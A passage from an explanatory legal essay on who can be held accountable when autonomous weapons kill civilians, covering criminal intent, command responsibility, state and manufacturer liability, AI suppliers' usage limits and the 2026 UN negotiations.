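Under both treaties, direct or indirect intent is enough for a conviction and negligence is not. The dispute is about recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. The Protocol requires that the accused acted "wilfully", which the Red Cross commentary and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have both taken to include recklessness. Many scholars think Article 30 excludes recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the ICC's judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as excluding *dolus eventualis* too. But Bo and colleagues treat the question as open, because Article 8 uses the word "intentionally", which might set a slightly different standard from Article 30.

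This dispute matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, whose users have usually seen the target. People who launch an autonomous weapon typically know there is a risk that civilians will die, but they neither want that nor know it will happen. A law that doesn't cover risk-taking will miss the most common kind of wrongdoing with these weapons.

Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examined whether a broader reading of the Rome Statute could cover people who knowingly take such risks. The article concerns partly autonomous weapons and software that helps to choose targets. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, even *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding in most situations where people and machines choose targets together, because automation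 changes what the people perceive. An operator who trusts the software too much may never consciously foresee the danger, and would then be at most negligent.

Prosecutors can rarely observe a state of mind, so they would look for documents. Bo and colleagues suggest that legal reviews of new weapons, which the Protocol requires, could contribute to manuals that tell users where a weapon does and does not work. A commander who signed for a manual that prohibits use in towns, then used the weapon in one, would struggle to deny knowing the risk. Skipping a legally required precaution, such as checking that a target is military, is not a war crime in itself, but it can be evidence that the accused meant to hit civilians.

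### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of a crime that somebody else committed. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the ICC can try
2. the commander knew about it or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known"
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation
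4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The words "should have known" make this much easier to prove than intent, because they cover commanders who were negligent about finding out. The Yugoslavia tribunal's rule was narrower and required that the commander "had reason to know". At the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in the Bosnian war, the judges treated the two phrases as equivalent. The appeal judges reversed them in 2004, rejecting negligence and requiring that the commander had information giving notice of subordinates' crimes.

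Suppose a drone operator learns from video that the brigade's drones attack ambulances, but keeps launching them near a hospital. The operator files reports, but the colonel in charge never asks for them. Under Article 28, the ICC could convict the colonel if a commander doing the job properly would have read the reports. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's Blaškić ruling, the colonel would be guilty only if alarming information was available, and the prosecutor would have to argue that unread reports met that test. If the operator had filed no reports, the ICC could still ask why the colonel had no system for obtaining them, while the Yugoslavia tribunal would almost certainly have acquitted.

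Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, warn that advocates of the broader standard cannot rely on Blaškić to support it. They also quote the judgment's statement that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. The judges were discussing a different charge, ordering a crime, which they held requires awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow. The statement still weakens the case against a commander who knew only of a small error rate. Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm. That applies to the first bad strike, but by the tenth, the earlier strikes would have given the commander warning.

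### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

In the ambulance example, a human operator commits the crime. If no human subordinate has done wrong, command responsibility applies only if the weapon can count as the subordinate. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, finds four obstacles to treating a weapon this way. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit the underlying crime. Commanders may not know enough about the software to anticipate what it will do. They can't punish a machine and may be unable to stop it in time. They also lack effective control if the weapon acts too fast for them or the communications link breaks.

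The decisive obstacle to convicting a commander is the absence of an underlying crime, because a machine has no guilty mind, however well it is supervised. The other obstacles vary with the weapon and the commander. Bo and colleagues report two scholars' view that commanders keep effective control if they can monitor the weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort the mission. Bo and colleagues also report that commanders might be negligent if they fail to install an update that would make the weapon more accurate. Human Rights Watch made the knowledge requirement look harder to meet than it would be at the ICC, because it relied on the Blaškić standard.

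Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows that the doctrine of command responsibility is still unsettled. It argues that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for weapons they should have known were defective. Following that recommendation would require states or judges to drop the rule that a subordinate must have committed a crime. It is simpler to treat the commander as the user of a weapon and ask what the commander knew. This also avoids treating the machine as a soldier whom the commander can blame.

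### One strike, three versions

Suppose a captain orders a drone launched to attack army trucks on a road behind the front, but it hits a minibus and kills six civilians. Because the captain gave the order, the main question is whether the captain is guilty of attacking civilians.

**The captain knows that the drone cannot tell civilians from military targets.** It attacks any vehicle it detects, and the captain knows that nearly all the traffic on the road is civilian. Even if the captain hoped the drone would hit a military target, knowing that it would almost certainly hit civilians is indirect intent, and the ICC could convict. The case is harder if most of the traffic is military. A prosecutor would then argue that the attack was indiscriminate, meaning that the weapon could not be aimed at a specific military target, and that the captain therefore intended to attack whoever was there.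 Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack based on a failure to distinguish, so the judges would have to infer the intent.

**The captain knows of a measured error rate.** In tests on similar roads, one attack in 50 hit a civilian vehicle. A 2% risk does not amount to knowing that this drone would hit civilians, so a charge under the Rome Statute would probably fail. But if the brigade launches 200 such drones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 98%, so the captain can be nearly certain that the campaign as a whole will kill civilians.

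A court would probably judge each attack separately. Otherwise, any army that fires thousands of shells would be guilty of attacking civilians, since it knows some will go astray. The main legal test for civilian deaths that an attacker expects is whether they are excessive. A 2% risk of killing six people is an average of 0.12 deaths per launch, and few judges would call that clearly excessive for an attack on an army truck.

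Where recklessness is enough for a conviction, the outcome depends on whether the risk was justifiable. If human pilots hit civilian vehicles more often than the weapon does, the captain has a good defence. The defence is much weaker if a safer weapon was available or the captain knew that the tests took place on empty roads. Commanders already face the question of what error rate they may accept, even with weapons that are not autonomous. The Lieber Institute mentions reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in about 20 seconds on average, with errors in about 10% of cases.

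**The captain has no warning.** The tests were honest and thorough, and nobody had reported a fault. The captain neither intended nor foresaw the deaths, so no criminal charge for attacking civilians would succeed. If a warning was available and the captain failed to read it, the captain was negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction under either treaty. Command responsibility doesn't apply, because no subordinate committed a crime.

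| What the captain knew | Attacking civilians, under the Rome Statute | Attacking civilians, where recklessness is enough | Command responsibility for the captain's superior | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot tell civilians apart, and most traffic is civilian | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed | Possible, if the superior knew or should have known | Available, but too mild |
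| One attack in 50 hits civilians | Likely to fail | Depends on whether the risk was justifiable | Only where the captain's recklessness is a crime | Possible if the captain broke the rules for using the drone |
| Nothing was wrong, as far as anyone knew | Fails | Fails | Fails | Only if the captain skipped a required check |

The captain who had no warning before the drone mistook a bus for a truck knows about the error the next morning. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act puts a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. If the robots run the same software, a commander should assume that they all have the fault until somebody shows otherwise. It is harder to say whether mistaking a bus for a truck also puts the commander on notice that the drone may fail to recognise a surrendering soldier.

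### Applying the rules to Zaporizhzhia

Whoever chose the gas station as a target in the July 2026 strike is the person most at risk of prosecution. To convict that person of attacking a civilian object, the prosecutor would have to prove that the station was civilian, that the accused knew this, and that the accused directed an attack at it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the case as hard because nobody selected the three victims, but this charge doesn't require that anyone did. It also would not matter which tank the software selected, or that the drone hit a wall before reaching one.

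The obvious defence is that the station supplied fuel to the Russians' enemy, which could make it a lawful target. The prosecutor could then rely instead on the charge of causing clearly excessive civilian harm, which would require proof that the accused knew the attack would cause such harm. The ICC used both charges in 2024, when it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants.

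A charge of attacking the three people themselves would be harder to prove. Whoever programmed the drone must have known that people stop at gas stations, but that is some way short of being virtually certain that the drone would hit them. A conviction would be more likely under a law that requires deaths and accepts recklessness. Causation is straightforward, since CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes the explosion scattering fragments over the area. It makes no difference that one victim, Tetiana Bubynets, died later in hospital.

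Evidence of recklessness might come from earlier flights. Ukraine says Russia's tests in the city began in May and, according to Meduza, had found similar wreckage before the attack. If the Russians knew that earlier drones had crashed among buildings and kept sending them, a court could infer that they accepted the danger. But drones without radio links send no data back, so their users may have learned little about where the drones came down.

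Command responsibility fits this case better than it fits most autonomous strikes. If human operators knowingly attacked a civilian object, they committed the underlying crime, and a superior who knew or should have known about it could also be guilty, even though the weapon was autonomous.

The practical obstacles are much larger. Russia is not a member of the ICC. Ukraine is, so the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed there, but it does not hold trials without the defendant. The data on the drone's computer, which included terrain images, according to Meduza, can show what somebody programmed the drone to attack, but not who that person was or what they believed about the station.

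### Mistakes by soldiers and mistakes by machines

Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, which it believed did not yet exist in 2015, because of the obstacles to convicting operators and commanders. It worried especially about the period before a weapon's first known failure. A commander may be innocent when a soldier murders civilians without warning, but the soldier is still guilty. If an autonomous weapon attacks civilians without warning, there may be nobody to convict, and the weapon could attack repeatedly before anyone has a duty to stop it.

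The American law professor Michael Schmitt defended the existing law in 2013. Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises this position as holding that operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including for assessing which precautions to take. The Lieber Institute reports that the United States also considers existing rules sufficient, as long as states check that new weapons comply with them.

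Schmitt is right that launching a machine does not end anyone's legal duties, and that a commander who uses a weapon known to be unable to recognize civilians is an ordinary war criminal. But under the Rome Statute, a commander can fail badly in the duty to take precautions and still lack the intent that a conviction requires. Human Rights Watch is therefore right that there is an accountability gap, but it overstates the gap by treating the weapon as the perpetrator even when a person chose an unlawful target, as may have happened in Zaporizhzhia.

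Kevin Jon Heller, a professor in Copenhagen and a special adviser to the ICC's prosecutor, accepts that there is an accountability gap but doubts that it counts against autonomous weapons. In a 2023 article, he pointed out that human soldiers also make mistakes that no court punishes. A soldier who attacks a car, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argued that the gap for machines should worry us only if it is larger than the gap for soldiers, and he expected machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

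"Larger" could refer to the number of deaths for which nobody is guilty or to their share of all deaths. In an invented example, soldiers kill 100 civilians, 20 through crimes for which a court could convict someone and 80 through honest mistakes. Machines doing the same work kill 50, and nobody is guilty of any of the deaths. The number of deaths without a culprit falls from 80 to 50, but their share rises from 80% to 100%. Anyone who cares mainly about saving lives will prefer the machines, but anyone who thinks each family is owed a culprit may not.

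Bo replies that the law is failing when soldiers' mistakes go unpunished, and that this failure doesn't justify accepting more impunity. Courts have tried few cases about how armies conduct attacks, partly because governments lack the will to pursue cases of unintended harm. Bo cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, and the commander trusts the estimate. Both blame bad intelligence, and they could also blame software if the strike relied on it.

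Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. Armies publish few figures on human errors in targeting, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not hold in a new place. Most armies also plan to combine people and machines, so both will contribute to many errors.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that these criticisms apply equally to people. No exercise can prepare a soldier for the fear of death, and training cannot cover every situation. Extensive statistics also exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. Heller thinks machines may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation.

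Heller is more persuasive on whether to use a weapon, since it would be strange to prefer more civilian deaths just to have someone to convict. But that does not settle how the law should treat the people who use it, which Heller says little about in the rejoinder. The difference between the two kinds of mistake also supports Bo's position. A soldier's split-second error is hard to predict and the next soldier may not repeat it, whereas a software fault is present in every copy and testers can measure it in advance. The people who field the software therefore usually have a better chance of foreseeing the harm than a frightened soldier does, so they have less excuse for it.

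### Discipline and a crime of recklessness

When a criminal charge fails, an army can still punish one of its own members for carelessness. Bo and colleagues give ignoring a weapon's manual and failing to take precautions as possible examples of negligence. Depending on the country, the penalty might be disciplinary or administrative, and some states also let courts punish certain negligent war crimes. American military law defines simple negligence as lacking the care a reasonably careful person would show in similar circumstances. Under that test, a prosecutor would not need to prove what the captain foresaw.

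Discipline is a better response than a war crimes trial to an officer who forgot to install an update. It can also be quick enough to remove a careless commander before the next launch. But an army disciplines only its own people, and it may have approved what they did. A Russian officer who followed orders in Zaporizhzhia has little reason to fear a Russian disciplinary board. A reprimand is also inadequate for a captain who knew that the six deaths were likely.

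A crime of recklessness would cover the cases between carelessness and intent. Judges could in effect create one by reading "intentionally" in Article 8 of the Rome Statute broadly, or states could write it into their own laws. States could also amend the statute, but an amendment that adds a crime binds only the members that accept it, and the United States, Russia and China are not members. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people for the risks they take and for failing to supervise machines, but fears that courts will put too much blame on operators, as they have in some crashes involving automated cars and aircraft.

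An offence aimed at autonomous weapons might punish anyone who authorises a launch while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the weapon will attack civilians. Judges could use Heller's comparison to decide whether the risk was justifiable, asking how well soldiers or other available weapons would have done. The offence could apply even if nobody dies. It should also cover the officials who approve a weapon for a type of mission, or it will fall mostly on the person who launches the weapon.

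Any such offence would give commanders a reason not to ask how often their drones hit civilians, because recklessness requires awareness. A captain who reads the test report and launches anyway may be guilty, while one who never opens it can claim to have foreseen nothing. To remove this incentive to stay ignorant, the law could also make it an offence to authorise an autonomous weapon without first checking its test results for the place and type of target. A prosecutor could prove that from the approval form, without showing what the commander was thinking.

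## When states and companies must answer

A criminal court can try the captain who launched the drone, but the victims' families may care more about the government that sent it. The government has money and can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts apply most of them as customary law.

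### Whose act a strike is

A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The first condition is easily met for armed forces, because Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, and an army is an organ. When a brigade launches a drone, the state is acting, whether a soldier, a timer or a neural network determines when it fires. This holds regardless of whether the machine is itself an agent. Under Article 7, a state also answers for soldiers who exceed their orders, so a government cannot deny that a strike was its own act by showing that the crew disobeyed instructions.

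A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation, which can take three forms. Restitution restores what was there before, compensation is payment for what cannot be restored, and satisfaction means acknowledging the wrong or apologising for it. If Russia broke the law in Zaporizhzhia, it would owe the three families money for lost support and suffering, and probably an acknowledgement.

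Such claims sometimes succeed. In 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held Uganda responsible for what its soldiers had done in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not they had followed orders. In 2022 the court set the compensation at $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people. Congo had filed the case in 1999 and asked for more than $11 billion.

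### Proving a breach

The second part, the breach, is much harder to establish. The articles do not require intent or carelessness, but many rules of international humanitarian law depend on what the attacker knew or could have checked. For example, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If an army tested its drone honestly, restricted its use sensibly and still hit a bus, it may have broken no rule and so owe the passengers' families nothing.

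Bo and colleagues count this among the main difficulties, because lawyers disagree about when an unintended strike is a breach. They add that many people share the duties, so it may be hard to tell when and where someone failed in one. That problem is less serious for state responsibility than in a criminal trial. If either the tester or the commander must have been negligent, and both are soldiers, the state is responsible whichever of them it was. The state may not be responsible if the negligent person was a civilian engineer at a private firm, since the firm is not normally an organ of the state.

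The ICJ's first case involved naval mines, a simple autonomous weapon. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the court never found out. But Albania kept a close watch on the channel, so the judges inferred that it knew about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. They accepted indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate freely there.

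A court could reason the same way about a drone. The state that launched it holds the test results, the orders and any logs, while the family has some debris. If the state refused to produce its records, judges could draw conclusions from the refusal. However, Albania's duty to warn was simple, and the only real question was whether it knew about the mines. A court judging a drone strike would also have to decide how much testing was enough.

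### Finding a court

Even a family with good evidence may have no court that will hear its claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The family therefore needs its own government to bring the claim and to keep any promise to pass on compensation.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had an automated air-defence system, Aegis, but its captain made the decision to fire. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the other victims. It did not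 admit legal liability, and the court never ruled on whether the captain's mistake was a breach.

State immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts, usually bars such claims in national courts. Italian courts tried to make an exception for victims of Nazi war crimes, including Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported to forced labour in 1944. Germany objected, and in 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated its immunity. The ICJ accepted that the crimes had happened but held that even grave violations by armed forces during a war do not remove immunity from civil claims.

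Ukraine's Supreme Court refused to follow this rule in 2022, when it decided that Russia could not claim immunity for harm done by its aggression. The Zaporizhzhia families could therefore probably win a judgment at home. Collecting the money could be harder, because courts in other countries may still recognise Russia's immunity.

Suing the attacking state in its own courts avoids the immunity problem but often fails for other reasons. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, holding that the law on compensation for official misconduct did not cover combat missions abroad. Germany had already made voluntary payments of $5,000.

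The European Court of Human Rights cannot help the Zaporizhzhia families either, because Russia left the European human rights convention in September 2022. Their best hope is a body that would handle claims from the whole war. A register in The Hague already records claims for damage that Russia has done in Ukraine since February 2022, and in December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide them. The commission could also avoid deciding whether each strike was lawful, because on one well-supported view Russia owes compensation for all the harm that followed from its illegal invasion.

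A UN commission set the precedent after Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. It awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for losses resulting from the invasion, regardless of whose military operations caused them. The money came from Iraqi oil sales, because the Security Council could force a defeated Iraq to pay. Russia could veto a similar demand against itself.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a more general solution in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as a careless road accident. Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. For example, an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. This would look like a war crime, but nobody could be convicted of it, so she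 argues that the state should be liable instead. She favours strict liability, under which the state pays even if everyone involved took proper care.

Strict liability for states already exists in space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. Canada did not have to show that a Soviet engineer had made a mistake. The rule makes sense because the launching state chooses to create the danger and knows most about it, while the people underneath can do nothing to avoid it. This reasoning carries over quite well to autonomous weapons.

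The 2016 proposal has a weak point, because it still covers only "violations". If an honest mistake is not a violation, a family has the same problem as before. Crootof's later version, also called *War Torts* (2022), solves this problem by making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, but it is far more expensive.

The obvious objection is cost. The captain's drone, with its known error rate, would kill an average of 0.12 civilians per launch. At $500,000 per death, the state would pay an average of $60,000 per launch, which could be more than the drone costs. Few governments would volunteer for this during a war, and those fighting for survival would have the strongest reason to refuse.

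But the cost also makes the scheme useful, because it gives armies a reason to reduce errors. Suppose better software would halve the errors and cost $10 million to develop. It would save $30,000 per launch, so it would pay for itself after about 330 launches. If only one family in ten manages to claim, that rises to about 3,300 launches, and an army that expects to launch 1,000 drones has no financial reason to develop the software. The incentive therefore depends on how easily victims can claim, and an army can save money by making claims difficult, for example by keeping no records or blaming the enemy.

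A rule that covers only autonomous weapons could push an army towards piloted ones that kill more civilians but require no compensation. The 2022 version addresses this by covering all weapons. Basing payments on lost earnings would make mistakes cheapest in poor countries, a problem that a fixed sum per death would address.

The last objection is that payment can replace condemnation. A government that pays a set price for each dead civilian may come to treat it as a licence fee, and a family may feel that it has sold its right to an explanation. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, so a commander who meant to kill civilians would still face trial. But the Iran Air settlement suggests that the worry is real, since it ended the only case in which judges might have said whether the attack was wrong. A war torts scheme could reduce this danger by requiring the state to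 publish an account of what happened before it pays.

### Suing the manufacturer

Some of the Iran Air families also sued in the United States, accusing the government of negligence and the companies that built Aegis of designing it badly. Their case, *Koohi v. United States*, shows how hard it is to win against either.

A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both the government and the companies in 1992. American law lets people sue the government for many wrongs, but not for those arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. The United States had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that the fighting in the Gulf was enough for the exclusion to apply. In the court's view, the exclusion reflects a principle that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the military directs force, even by mistake. Letting the families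 sue the companies would have imposed that duty indirectly.

A second defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

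1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government chose the design, and a jury should not second-guess that choice by making the contractor pay. This makes sense for a hatch but fits a neural network less well, because an army may specify how often a drone should recognise a truck without knowing what features the software will use. A family could therefore argue that nobody in government approved the design that failed. That is a promising answer to *Boyle*, but not to the combat defence in *Koohi*, which does not depend on specifications.

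The third condition rewards ignorance, as a crime of recklessness does, because a company that never tests its drone near buildings knows of no dangers there to report. Contractors have the least protection when they hide a fault or break the military's instructions, because then the military did not make the choice that caused the harm.

Foreign victims face more obstacles because American courts are reluctant to apply American law to events abroad. None of these obstacles depends on the drone's quality, so a family suing the maker of a dangerous drone might lose before a judge heard any evidence about the software.

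### Making companies liable

The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises a proposal by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz for a treaty that would make companies liable for the weapons they develop and place enforceable duties on states that deploy unpredictable ones. Making developers liable is attractive because they know most about a weapon's faults and can correct every copy at once. At present they face little risk of liability to victims. The European Union's AI Act does not change this, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

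Manufacturers would object to being held liable because they do not choose where an army uses their drones. They are right when a commander sends a drone tested for open ground into a city. They would also add the cost of insurance to the price or ask the government to cover their losses, so taxpayers might still pay. It seems best to make the state pay the victims first, then let it recover the money from a company that concealed a fault or skipped tests it had promised. Victims' families would not have to prove whether the state or the company was to blame, and the company would still have a reason to test.

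Liability also needs a limit. Investigators found Nvidia computers in the Russian drones, but a company that makes ordinary computers cannot test what someone else's software will attack. The developers who trained that software to recognise propane tanks contributed much more directly to the harm, although courts outside Russia probably cannot hold them to account.

### Limits set by AI suppliers

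Some companies have tried to control the use of their AI through contracts. These limits have been changing quickly, mostly toward fewer restrictions. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that week. The agreement ruled out using OpenAI's models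 to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied even if the government thought a weapon was lawful, while OpenAI's wording mostly repeats rules that the Pentagon already has and can change.

A supplier's refusal can prevent harm, and it comes from people who understand the software. But it is a weak form of accountability. The victims are not parties to the contract, so they cannot enforce it, and a supplier may not know what its customer is doing on a classified network. An army can also switch to a competitor. It is also odd for a private company to decide how a democracy may fight, though less so if legislators had set the limits.

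### What the UN experts agreed

The UN expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its accountability clauses go back to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December that contained five of them:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.
- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command.
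- States should provide understandable controls, instructions and training.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, and to act on them.

The fourth clause could apply to a software company, since any company is within some state's jurisdiction. But the draft gave victims no right to compensation and no outside body to complain to. The fifth clause left investigation to the state whose weapon had killed them. In Bovens's terms, the army would explain itself to a forum that its own government controls.

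Delegates argued about that clause on 2 September. Ukraine said that the duties to suppress and investigate violations were customary law and did not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". But the chair explained the next day that he had cut the investigation clause to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript for 3 September).

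He also removed a paragraph about making, acquiring and transferring weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion matters for companies because a rule on manufacture and transfer would have applied well before anyone launched a weapon.

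Britain objected to the word "traceable" elsewhere in the text. Its delegate said engineers use it for reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, and generally not for finding the person who must answer for the system. The delegate is right about the usage, so a weapon could be traceable in the engineers' sense and still fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

The definition of the weapons also changed, as Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the definition now covers weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of an autonomous attack resulting in loss of life. Sari worries that the looser wording might include a distant sensor simply because its data could feed an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have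 to review the sensor as if it were a weapon. A broad definition helps accountability, however, because an army cannot escape the rules by splitting a weapon into separate parts.

According to the chair's last explanation, in a United Nations transcript of 4 September, a weapon does not count as autonomous if people have chosen the specific group of targets, such as a particular military formation. It does count if they have named only a class of objects and the system chooses among them, as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did.

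States decide how strong these requirements are. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" reflects obligations a state already has, and that nobody has to share source code or training data. An investigator may need that code and data to find out why a drone attacked a bus.

### The Red Cross's proposed prohibitions

The ICRC thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations but asked for two more rules. The first, in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC and the UN also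 want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict. The experts' draft already prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

The ICRC gives several reasons for protecting people from these weapons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them.

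The second rule exists because a tank stays a military object, while a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. A drone programmed to attack buses on that route would not detect that the bus had regained its protection.

Both rules would have applied to the reported cases from Ukraine. The first would have prohibited the drones near Bakhmut because they targeted soldiers. The second would have prohibited sending an autonomous drone to a gas station, even one supplying the army, because a gas station is not military by nature. The rules would also make a breach much easier to prove. A family would need to show only what the software was programmed to target, which investigators can sometimes determine from the wreckage. It would not have to prove what the commander expected or how much testing was reasonable.

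A complete ban would prevent an army from using autonomous weapons against advancing infantry, even in a field with no civilians, where the weapons might be more accurate than soldiers. Heller's comparison with human soldiers counts against the ban there. But if the rule made an exception for such fields, somebody would have to judge whether civilians were present, and armies under pressure will be too ready to decide that there are none. I therefore expect the simple rule to protect more people, although nobody has data on this.

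### The November 2026 review conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to the November conference with a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement. Support was broad, though the two counts cited here come from advocates of a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the states that accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, and JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also called the experts' text a sufficient foundation.

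Russia had stated its opposition in September, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that they can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria had already argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

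The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

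The expert group has until 2028 to write the instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended it as a step forward.

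Russia is partly right that existing law is enough. Attacking a civilian gas station is illegal whatever weapon is used. But existing law is unclear about when an unintended strike is a breach, how much testing a state owes the people a weapon could harm, and who must compensate them. A legal instrument would help courts even if it clarified only the first two points.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. States that join can also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to do with the landmine ban in 2025.

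## How an account of a strike is obtained

Trials, compensation claims and parliamentary inquiries depend on information that the attacking side mostly holds. For an autonomous weapon, this information starts to accumulate years before the launch, when lawyers and testers first examine the weapon.

| Record | Who holds it | Who can usually see it | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Defence ministry lawyers | The ministry | Secrecy, or an update that nobody reviews |
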